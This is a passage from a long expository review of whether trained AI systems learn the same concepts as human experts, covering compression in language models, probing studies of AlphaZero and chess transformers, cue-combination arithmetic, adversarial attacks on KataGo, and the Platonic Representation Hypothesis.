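Research on language models has reopened the question. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed an open model with 7 billion parameters through training and found both phases. They also scored 47 models on economy, meaning how much information a model's internal representations carry about the text that follows for each bit they carry about the text before. Models that scored higher on this measure tended to have better average performance on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. But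 the method still groups continuous values, though more smoothly than bins do, and most of the results cover only single words or short runs of words.

A test on pictures suggests the opposite. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models scenes of three to ten simple objects and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes could recover almost everything about the scene from the models' hidden layers, including the sphere's material, the colours of background objects and how noisy the picture was. They had difficulty only with the sphere's position. But the models' final scores for "yes" and "no" mostly contained information that affects the answer.

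Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that so much information survives because the design of these networks carries the contents of each layer forward to the next, which works against compression. A general-purpose model also has to be able to answer later questions about anything in the picture, so any detail could turn out to be relevant. Sotala's argument should therefore fit a system trained for one task better than a general assistant. Probes detect what information is present, not whether the model uses it, so these models may still have based each answer on only a few cues.

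### When two cues do the same job

Suppose a network is trained to tell pictures of red triangles from pictures of blue squares. It can do this using shape alone or colour alone. Each is a smallest sufficient set of cues, so a preference for small sets doesn't favour either one. The information bottleneck doesn't either, because both cues divide the training pictures into the same two groups. The cues give different answers only for pictures that combine them differently, such as a blue triangle.

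A *Markov boundary* is a minimal set of variables that carries all the available information about an outcome. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) notes that an outcome can have several of these when variables are redundant. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) gives a test for whether there is only one. It calls a variable essential if removing it loses information about the outcome even when all the others remain. The Markov boundary is unique only if the essential variables together carry all the available information about the outcome. In the example, neither shape nor colour is essential because each can stand in for the other. That leaves no essential variables, so the Markov boundary is not unique.

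In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two kinds of image-recognition network on pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets, two of these features always went together, so either one gave the answer. When those two were shape and colour, a probe could read colour from the trained network almost perfectly but did considerably worse with shape. In some layers of one network, shape was even harder to read than before training. When the two were shape and texture, shape dominated. The order of dominance (colour, shape, texture) matched how easily probes could read these features from an untrained network. This suggests that the network's design determined which feature dominated, since either would have solved the task.

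Researchers now distinguish a cue's *predictivity* from its *availability*. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines predictivity as how often the cue gives the right answer, and availability as how easily a model can extract and use it. Predictivity depends on the task, but availability depends partly on the learner. The features a network learns early are usually simple, and they tend to dominate its internal representations, according to *Representation biases* (2025).

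A cue's ease of use can matter more than its reliability. In another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the harder cue was right 90 percent of the time, but in some cases an easier, less reliable cue still suppressed it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in every training example. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. All the networks they trained relied on the digit alone, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Larger networks and combinations of several networks did the same. By treating the highest-ranked components of a network as its most important features, the 2026 work did produce networks that responded to the photograph, so the preference for simple cues is strong but not inevitable.

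Cues are rarely perfectly redundant outside such experiments. Even a little noise in one cue can make it less reliable than the other, and a learner with enough examples could then detect the difference. But when both cues are sometimes wrong, using both may work better than relying on one.

### One strong cue or a hundred weak ones

Suppose that one cue gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. Another 101 cues are each right only 60 percent of the time, but their errors are independent. A learner could follow the strong cue or take a majority vote of the weak ones. For an odd number n of weak cues, each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

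P = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of correct cues, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k cues from n. Five weak cues give 68 percent, 17 give 80 percent and all 101 give about 98 percent.

Someone who can keep only about five things in mind should rely on the strong cue, while a machine can easily count all 101 votes. Both would be using their capacity well, yet they would have no cues in common. Adding the strong cue to the machine's vote, with the extra weight it deserves, would improve the machine's accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

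Sotala's third premise holds when a few cues are enough to settle the decision. When every cue leaves some doubt, no particular number of cues is "necessary" in his sense, and each additional independent cue can make the decision slightly more reliable.

The example also shows that a compact representation can depend on many cues. If the weak cues are equally reliable whichever answer is correct, the minimal sufficient statistic for all 101 cues is the number that point to "yes". This count is between 0 and 101, so it takes less than seven bits to store. A network could compress its input perfectly by keeping only this count, and still use 101 cues where an expert uses one.

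In practice, cues often go wrong together. Several blood tests may all be high because of the same unrelated infection, for instance. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two cues, then n cues are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Small correlations do a lot of damage:

| Correlation between errors | Number of independent cues that 101 are worth | Accuracy of the majority vote |
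|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 98% |
| 0.01 | about 50 | 93% |
| 0.05 | about 17 | 80% |
| 0.10 | about 9 | 73% |

At a correlation of 0.05, the vote is no better than the single strong cue. At 0.10 it is worse, and adding more cues hardly helps because they are never equivalent to more than ten independent ones. These accuracies are approximate because they also depend on when the cues fail together. For example, if the cues are independent in 90 percent of cases and either all right or all wrong in the other 10 percent, the correlation is still 0.10, but the vote is right about 94 percent of the time. How much a machine gains from using many cues therefore depends on both the field and the machine.

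A learner also has to find out which cues work. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The learner picks the rule with the lowest total cost:

cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits are the price of the rule's imperfect predictions. With few examples, a short rule wins. With many, a longer and more accurate rule earns back its length.

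The strong cue is right 80 percent of the time, which leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty per case. The 101 weak cues together are right 98 percent of the time, which leaves about 0.15 bits. If the rule for the weak cues takes 1,000 more bits to describe, or roughly ten per cue, it becomes the better choice after about 1,700 examples. Until then, even a machine with unlimited memory should prefer the single cue. Many specialists would need years to see that many cases and learn how each one turned out.

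Marty and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to classify coloured pictures of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The shape of the digit determined the answer, but colour offered an easier shortcut. Some pictures also carried a watermark that was highly predictive but hard to learn, since using it meant memorising many separate patterns. As the theory predicted, networks given more data switched from colour to shape, which is the cue a person would use. With still more data, they stopped relying on shape alone and started using the watermarks, which may fail in a new setting. A learner can therefore use the same cues as people at one stage and later move to cues that people would never use.

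### Limits of the task and limits of the brain

In *Comparing the Visual Representations and Performance of Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Christopher Bates (2019) point out that people cannot take in every detail of a scene, so they summarize it, attend to one part after another and hold what matters in working memory. This is a reason to doubt that experts are economical only because their tasks reward it. The image-recognition networks of the time rarely had such limits, or any of the habits people have developed to cope with them.

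If experts use few cues because they cannot handle more, there is less reason to expect a machine that can handle more to settle on the same few. Jacobs and Bates attribute some differences between people and networks to capacity and others to how each learns. The networks learned from labelled still images, whereas people learn by moving and acting in a three-dimensional world that they can hear as well as see.

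One way to separate the two influences would be to give a network human limits and see whether its representations become more human-like. Jacobs and Bates expected such limits to produce better models of human vision and speculated that AI would need them to progress. Attention did become central to AI, but the attention mechanism in today's language models can weigh every part of the available text at once, while a person has to move from one part to the next.

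In the family of models that Conklin and colleagues studied, finding a good compression seems to take capacity. They compared models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The two larger models came close to the theoretical limit on compression, while the smallest moved away from it late in training. If limited size forced a model to be economical, the smallest should have compressed most. This kind of economy is measured in bits, not in the number of cues, but the results do show that a learner can become more economical without a tight limit on its size.

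Experts' representations are probably compact because experts neglect two kinds of cues. They ignore irrelevant cues, and the task can explain this, since Saxe and colleagues' networks learned to do the same. They also neglect weak cues that would have helped a little, which is one reason simple formulas often beat them. Limits on memory and attention better explain this second kind of neglect, and a machine need not share those limits. Sotala's overlap is therefore most likely where a few strong cues nearly settle the answer, and least likely where the useful information is spread across many weak ones.

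### Two opposed views from the same period

Others doubted that learning from data would lead to human-like models at all. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that human-like learning needs more than recognising patterns. People build causal models that explain what they see. From infancy they have an intuitive physics, which includes expecting objects to persist and not pass through each other. They also assemble new concepts from familiar parts, which lets them learn from very few examples. Lake and his colleagues compared a network that had learned to play Atari games from about 900 hours of experience per game with a human player who had practised for about two hours.

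Sotala cites this work when he says that the models in current systems are much more limited than people's. He also borrows its distinction between recognising patterns and building models, and assumes that future AI will do both. But he does not say how machines will acquire the missing abilities.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thought that researchers should stop trying to give machines the cues that people use. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes the same pattern in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build in their own understanding of a problem, which helps for a while, and then a general method that uses far more computation overtakes them. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human knowledge of the game. The same thing happened in Go about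 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the methods that keep improving as computers get faster.

The chess example complicates Sotala's first premise. The 1997 program searched far more positions than any person could, though not all of them, and it needed much less knowledge of chess than a master has. Evidently, a machine can use computation in place of some of the regularities that a person would have to learn.

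Sutton's essay is otherwise compatible with Sotala's prediction. It is about what researchers should build into a system, and a general method might arrive at human-like concepts by itself. But Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that we shouldn't look for simple ways to describe them. His view gives little reason to expect the same short list of cues in every expert.

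Sutton's view has held up better as a forecast of how capable AI would be built. The leading systems of 2026 are large networks trained with general methods, whose abilities do not depend on hand-built modules for physics or causes. Some of what Lake and his co-authors found missing has appeared through training. Karvonen's chess models, for example, developed an internal representation of the board that affected their moves. But machines still need far more experience than people do. Language models learn from trillions of words or parts of words, which Conklin and colleagues describe as more language than a person would hear in 200 lifetimes. Lake and his co-authors may well have been right about how people learn, but machines have become very capable without learning that way.

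The success of language models does not fit Sutton's lesson perfectly either. He wanted systems that make discoveries as people do, not systems that contain "what we have discovered". Language models learn from text that is full of human discoveries, and developers then train many of them further on people's judgements of their answers. Conklin and colleagues measured how much information each of their 47 models carried about which of two answers people preferred. This measure correlated with benchmark performance at 0.76, compared with 0.52 for economy. A language model may use a human concept because it is the best way to handle the problem, or because the model picked it up from human writing. A system that masters a difficult task without any human examples gives a cleaner test of Sotala's argument.

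## What do superhuman chess and Go programs know?

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. According to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about two. Deep Blue's knowledge of chess came from its designers. Later programs have become far stronger by playing against themselves, and some were trained without any human games. Any human concepts inside those programs must have arisen in training.

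### Deep Blue's search and its borrowed knowledge

Deep Blue chose its moves by building a tree of possible moves, replies and further replies. It scored the positions at the tips of the tree, then worked backwards, assuming each side would pick its best move. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, describes the 480 custom chips that did most of this searching and scoring. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, also credit the victory to search extensions, which follow some promising or dangerous lines much further than the rest.

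The scores came from a hand-written evaluation function with roughly 8,000 features. The designers tried to include every consideration they could find in chess books, such as king safety, and added terms to address weaknesses they noticed in the machine's play.

Deep Blue shared many cues and concepts with human players because people had built them in, but it chose its moves differently. The masters De Groot studied thought of good moves early, whereas Deep Blue relied on much cruder judgement and an enormous search. Its victory refutes the claim that a machine has to reach its moves the way a grandmaster does, but leaves open whether a machine could play at that level with none of a grandmaster's concepts.

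A program can play chess endings perfectly without any concepts by looking up its moves in a table. Programmers have built such tables by working backwards from checkmate, and they cover every position with seven or fewer pieces. But nobody can build one for the whole game, so this example refutes the necessity claim only for small tasks, which Sotala's first premise already sets aside.

### What AlphaZero learned from the rules

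AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and a neural network with random weights, so it had to learn even that losing a queen is bad. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search then tries promising moves, runs the network on the positions they lead to, and focuses on the moves that turn out well. After 800 of these trials, AlphaZero plays a move. The search usually chooses better than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search favored, as well as the final result of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

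In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They trained linear probes on the network's activity as it processed positions from 100,000 human games, at every layer and at many points in its training. Some of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

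The probes could detect many of these concepts in the trained network, including whether a player was in check, could capture the opponent's queen or was threatened with checkmate on the next move. They could also predict much of Stockfish's overall score for a position. Before the network was trained, the probes did badly on most concepts. Their accuracy usually stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. Probes trained on random labels could not predict those labels.

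McGrath and colleagues also tried to reproduce AlphaZero's evaluations with a weighted sum of human concepts. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) and space were the first to carry weight, after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became important from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those beginners learn.

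Kramnik found that skills appeared in a similar order when he studied games between versions of AlphaZero, before seeing the other results. The version from training step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material and lost all 100 games against the version from step 32,000. The next version, from step 64,000, judged king safety better. The version from step 128,000 could tell which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice and then defended successfully.

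This is strong evidence for the tendency claim. AlphaZero never saw a human game, and its training did not reward it for resembling people. It also matched human concepts much more closely than an untrained network did. Some of these concepts, such as check, are close to the rules of chess, so any competent player would need them. King safety is stronger evidence, because it is a judgement that people developed over centuries of play.

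### What the probes leave open

A probe can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it. In an earlier, longer version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain why the usual remedy, intervening on the concept, is difficult in chess. If a queen is shielding her king from an enemy rook, moving her to safety removes the threat to capture her but puts the king in check. Changing the network's internal activity instead avoids this problem, but may create a state that no real position would produce.

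The study therefore does not prove that AlphaZero uses the concepts, but Kramnik's observations make this more likely, because the concepts seem to affect AlphaZero's play at about the time the probes begin to find them.

Some concepts hardly showed up. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. Human players watch this number because such pawns get in the bishop's way. Many of the other concepts also involved pawns. This may reflect a limit of the probes, which could use only a small part of the network's activity, and a position usually contains many pawns.

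By contrast, information about threats and differences in material was easiest to read in an early layer of well-trained networks and much harder to read in later layers. The network may use these concepts as intermediate results and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that linear probes miss. During training, AlphaZero's version of threats became more like Stockfish's and then less like it. Most of the patterns extracted from the later layers without human labels remained unexplained.

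In all 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score most overestimated White's chances, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a capture like this because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the moves that follow. The concepts a network develops thus depend partly on what the rest of the system does.

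AlphaZero also developed its openings differently from human players. Recorded games from before 1800 nearly always begin with the king's pawn, and players added other openings over the following centuries. AlphaZero began by treating all first moves alike and then narrowed them down. Separate training runs sometimes produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two replies that strong players consider about equally good. In two training runs, AlphaZero gave one of them, the Berlin defence, a probability of around 90 percent, and in two others it gave the same reply less than 8 percent. Chance can evidently decide which option a system learns when two work equally well.

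### Move 37

AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that had learned partly from human games, played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some people thought that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake, according to David Silver, who helped to lead the project, in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000, according to Press and Golubev (2026), *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*.

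People already had the concept of a shoulder hit, but AlphaGo used it where they would not have considered it. Silver reports that its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, discovered the standard corner sequences that players had refined over centuries. Within its 40 days of training, it also replaced some of them with sequences of its own. Marty and colleagues' networks likewise stopped using the cue that people would use.

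### Looking for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people don't. They started with AlphaZero's choices, whereas McGrath and colleagues had started with human concepts and so could only find what people already knew.

They first selected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever separates such versions should be fairly advanced. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with inferior lines that the search had also considered. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers v, such that

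v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in an inferior one. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition means that the good plan contains at least as much of it throughout. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. Among the directions that fit, the method favours those with few non-zero numbers, because a concept should leave out what is irrelevant.

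To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. At each layer they calculated the *rank* of the activity, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe it. At layer 19 the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, out of a possible 16,384. At the layer that proposes moves, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. They took the higher ranks for AlphaZero's games as a sign that those games contain concepts missing from human play, and searched those two layers.

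Most of the candidates they found were useless, since many were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each candidate, the researchers collected other positions in which it favoured AlphaZero's plan. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, one that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. In the examples they report, students learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Brief training on a small set of positions brought a student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

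The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from the main directions of activity in human games, then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters.

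In the position that illustrates one surviving concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but Black's pawn had moved to h6 and left the king less secure. This let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would have been losing.

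Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and about sacrificing a queen, but they didn't expect the two to go together here. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate certain concepts with certain positions, and that AlphaZero has different associations. For example, it puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. On this reading, much of what AlphaZero knows and people don't consists of new combinations of ideas that people already have.

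However, the method would probably miss anything stranger, because it can find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network, and the researchers wanted concepts that people could learn. The 97.6 percent figure doesn't measure how alien AlphaZero is either, because the filter also removes concepts that the student already knew.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, still without being told what the concepts were.

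| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before studying and 47 percent afterwards. Their results got better on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. A puzzle counted as solved if the answer matched the move AlphaZero chose.

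Four people are too few to settle much, as the researchers acknowledge. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but if we treat the 13 concepts as separate observations, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. A gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but if we count only how many concepts went up or down, a split at least as lopsided as eight to two would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time.

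The study also had no comparison group. The grandmasters may have improved because they got used to the puzzles, or because they learned to distrust the natural move and look for something odd. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but think it less likely in players who search for surprising moves all the time. In a better test, some grandmasters would see AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles based on *other* concepts. If they improved just as much, the particular concepts would not explain the improvement.

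The comparison of ranks is also hard to interpret because it counts directions of activity, and nobody knows how many directions make up a concept. A direction along which activity barely varies can count as much as an important one. AlphaZero's network also learned from its own games, so it may represent them in finer detail than human games even if they contain no new ideas. Greater variety in AlphaZero's positions doesn't explain the difference, though. It should also have raised the rank of the raw input, which was 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human ones.

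AlphaZero very probably knows things about chess that grandmasters don't, since it beats them. The study adds some evidence that a few of these things can be isolated and taught, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many there are.

### Deeper layers and shuffled pieces

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about how human-like a strong chess network is. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested whether probes could detect six strategic concepts in the network, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge).

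In the early layers (2 to 5 of 18), the probes were typically right 70 to 85 percent of the time. By layer 15, their accuracy had fallen to 50–65 percent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become more "alien" as it computes its move.

McGrath and colleagues also saw some concepts fade in AlphaZero's later layers, and their less dramatic explanations may apply here. The last layers produce a move, which may no longer require a description of the position. The early layers are close to the raw board input, so high accuracy there may reflect that input as much as anything the network has computed.

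Late processing is not necessarily inhuman either. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examined Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at any chosen rating. When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, so that the network imitated stronger human players, the computation behind every type of move in the study shifted towards later layers. The largest shift, for moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, was nearly one layer out of eight.

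Lomasov and colleagues also used Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. The rules of play barely change, but memorised openings become useless. The transformer's rating is about 2750 in ordinary chess and closer to an amateur's in Chess960. The researchers trained probes on ordinary positions and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts, 40 for each concept. For knight outposts, the accuracy of the best type of probe fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent. Across all the concepts and types of probe, accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points, which is less than the "10-20%" suggested in the paper's summary.

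These figures suggest that the network's version of each concept is partly tied to familiar arrangements of the pieces. The same is true of people, since the chunks that chess players remember are tied to particular squares. But top grandmasters are still very strong at Chess960, while the transformer loses most of its strength. The probes are still right about 70 percent of the time, so worse recognition of these concepts cannot explain so large a drop. The network probably has more trouble judging what to do about the concepts than recognising them.

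### Putting an engine's reasons into words

Press and Golubev study engines without looking inside them. Their method, BinProp, has a language model write short programs that each check a position for one feature, or *motif*, such as being ahead in material. It tests every motif on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. The side to move was ahead in material in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones, so BinProp keeps that motif. It rejects motifs that barely distinguish winning positions from losing ones and those that mostly duplicate a better motif.

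To explain why Stockfish rates one move above another, BinProp looks for motifs that tend to appear after the better move and not after the worse one. Accidental differences are easy to find. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate the two sets of positions perfectly but have nothing to do with who is winning. Press and Golubev therefore also test each motif on positions where the player chose the better move but later lost the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups of positions.

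Language models did badly when simply asked for motifs. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1 percent, and BinProp raised this to 29.6 percent, the best result of the eight models. Many of the motifs would be familiar to any club player. For example, most of the models found that it helps to have more material, or to have two bishops when the opponent doesn't. Others were odd, such as one that counted only the pieces on a block of 16 central squares.

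Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred BinProp's in 59.9 percent of their 232 choices. The margin of error runs from 48.5 to 70.9 percent, which includes an even split, so they may have had no real preference.

The score of 29.6 percent is low partly because it is hard to choose the right motif. If someone who knew the answers picked the best motif for each position from all those the eight models had selected, the score would be 66 percent. Short, readable rules therefore capture much of what separates strong moves from weaker ones, at least in hindsight. Press and Golubev do not claim that Stockfish uses these rules. Their results show how well human concepts can describe an engine's choices, but provide little evidence about what is inside it.

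### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, a player captures a whole connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues exploited this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Even amateurs could beat their program.

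In the winning strategy, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, used this strategy to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

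An ordinary player can trace a ring of connected stones, count the empty points next to it and see whether it is in danger. KataGo seems to lack a reliable concept of a group in danger. It probably relies on a shortcut that works for almost every group in its self-play games, where large rings under attack are rare. According to one conjecture, the network passes information about safety from each stone to its neighbours, so in a ring the information circulates and gets counted more than once.

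Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already introduced the first by adding positions with such rings to its training, but a newly trained attacker still won 91 percent of its games. The researchers next put KataGo through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a new attacker won 81 percent. Finally, they replaced the network with a type that can compare distant parts of the board directly, and an attacker won 78 percent. Most of the successful attacks were again variations on the ring.

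The third result counts against the idea that the original network's design was the cause. Extra training failed, which suggests that the programs learned to recognise particular dangerous rings without learning the general rule. But nobody has shown that the network lacks the rule. It might contain the rule but override it, as Leela's late layers did with some winning sacrifices.

Whether KataGo's defeats count against the necessity claim depends on how we define expert level. If it means winning against skilled people in normal play, KataGo far exceeds it without reliably grasping a concept that competent amateurs understand, so that concept is not necessary. If an expert must also handle rare positions and a hostile opponent, KataGo falls short, and the missing concept may be the reason. Under either definition, the defeats show that a program can be much better than people on average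 without having learned everything they know.

### How professionals changed after AlphaGo

Go professionals have had years to learn from programs that play better than they do. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's preferred move. The quality of play rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also made more moves not previously recorded in the same situation, and these new moves were more likely to be good than before.

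A program supplied the measure of quality, so players who imitate programs will tend to score well. This is only a limited problem, because the programs are stronger than the players. It is harder to tell what the professionals have learned. Silver says that they study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, which have become standard in top-level play, but a professional can memorise such a sequence without understanding why it works. Moves in situations that neither the player nor a program has seen before would be better evidence of new concepts. Schut and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, using unseen puzzles.

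## Do separately trained AI systems come to represent the world in the same way?

AlphaZero seems to have come to prefer one reply in the Ruy Lopez by chance, and how a system represents what it sees might also depend on chance. But networks with different designs and training data may still develop similar internal representations, which researchers call *convergence*. If they do, the structure of the task or of the world may be shaping those representations, and it could shape those of human experts in the same way. That would indirectly support Sotala's prediction.

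### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and according to the hypothesis, a network that learns enough from either should come to represent the same underlying world.

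Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, because one may describe a picture with 768 numbers and another with 1,024, in no common order. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network places close together. They gave both networks the same n items, found the k nearest neighbours of each item inside each network, and counted the neighbours that the two lists had in common:

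overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here A(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in one network, and B(i) is the corresponding set in the other. A score of 1 means every item has the same k nearest items in both networks. With n items, two unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average.

The first test covered 78 vision networks that differed in design, training goals and training pictures. Huh and colleagues scored each network on 19 image-classification tasks and grouped them by how well they did. Within each group, they then measured neighbour overlap, using 1,000 photographs of places and ten neighbours for each. Networks that did well on many tasks overlapped more with one another than weak networks did.

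The second test compared vision networks, which received 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which received only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. Better vision networks also matched the language models more closely. Longer, more detailed captions increased agreement further.

The highest score in this second test was 0.16, so on average a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but the representations in the two kinds of network are far from identical. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

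### Why there might be few ways to succeed

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. One is that every additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell cats from cars can rely on outlines, textures or backgrounds, but one that must also count objects and name materials has fewer options. Results from CLIP, a vision network trained on pictures with captions, fit this explanation. Its representations were more similar to those of language models than other vision networks' were, and they became less similar after further training on the single task of sorting photographs into categories. The similarity may also have fallen because CLIP lost what it had learned from captions.

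Network size is another possible cause. If there is a best representation, small networks may be unable to express it and so end up with different approximations, while larger networks can reach it. But a large network could also represent the same data in many convoluted ways. Huh and colleagues therefore propose a third cause, that training favours simple solutions, especially in larger networks. However, what counts as simple depends partly on the network. Hermann and Lampinen's networks could have used either shape or colour, and the networks' design seems to have determined which one dominated.

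The hypothesis also has a proof for an idealised world. Events happen one after another, and a camera or a sentence records each of them without losing anything. A network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough data, its lists of numbers f(a) and f(b) for two observations satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + a constant

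where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The probabilities depend only on the events, so a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from words will find the same similarities. Real observations do lose information, though. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues give themselves, and few captions mention everything in a picture. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds a philosophical objection: a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so it can't be what the networks' representations are converging to.

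Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had already argued that networks that succeed at a hard task are more likely to be alike than networks that succeed at an easy one, because fewer networks of a given size can do the hard task. They call this the *contravariance principle* and use it to explain why networks trained on practical tasks resemble parts of the brain.

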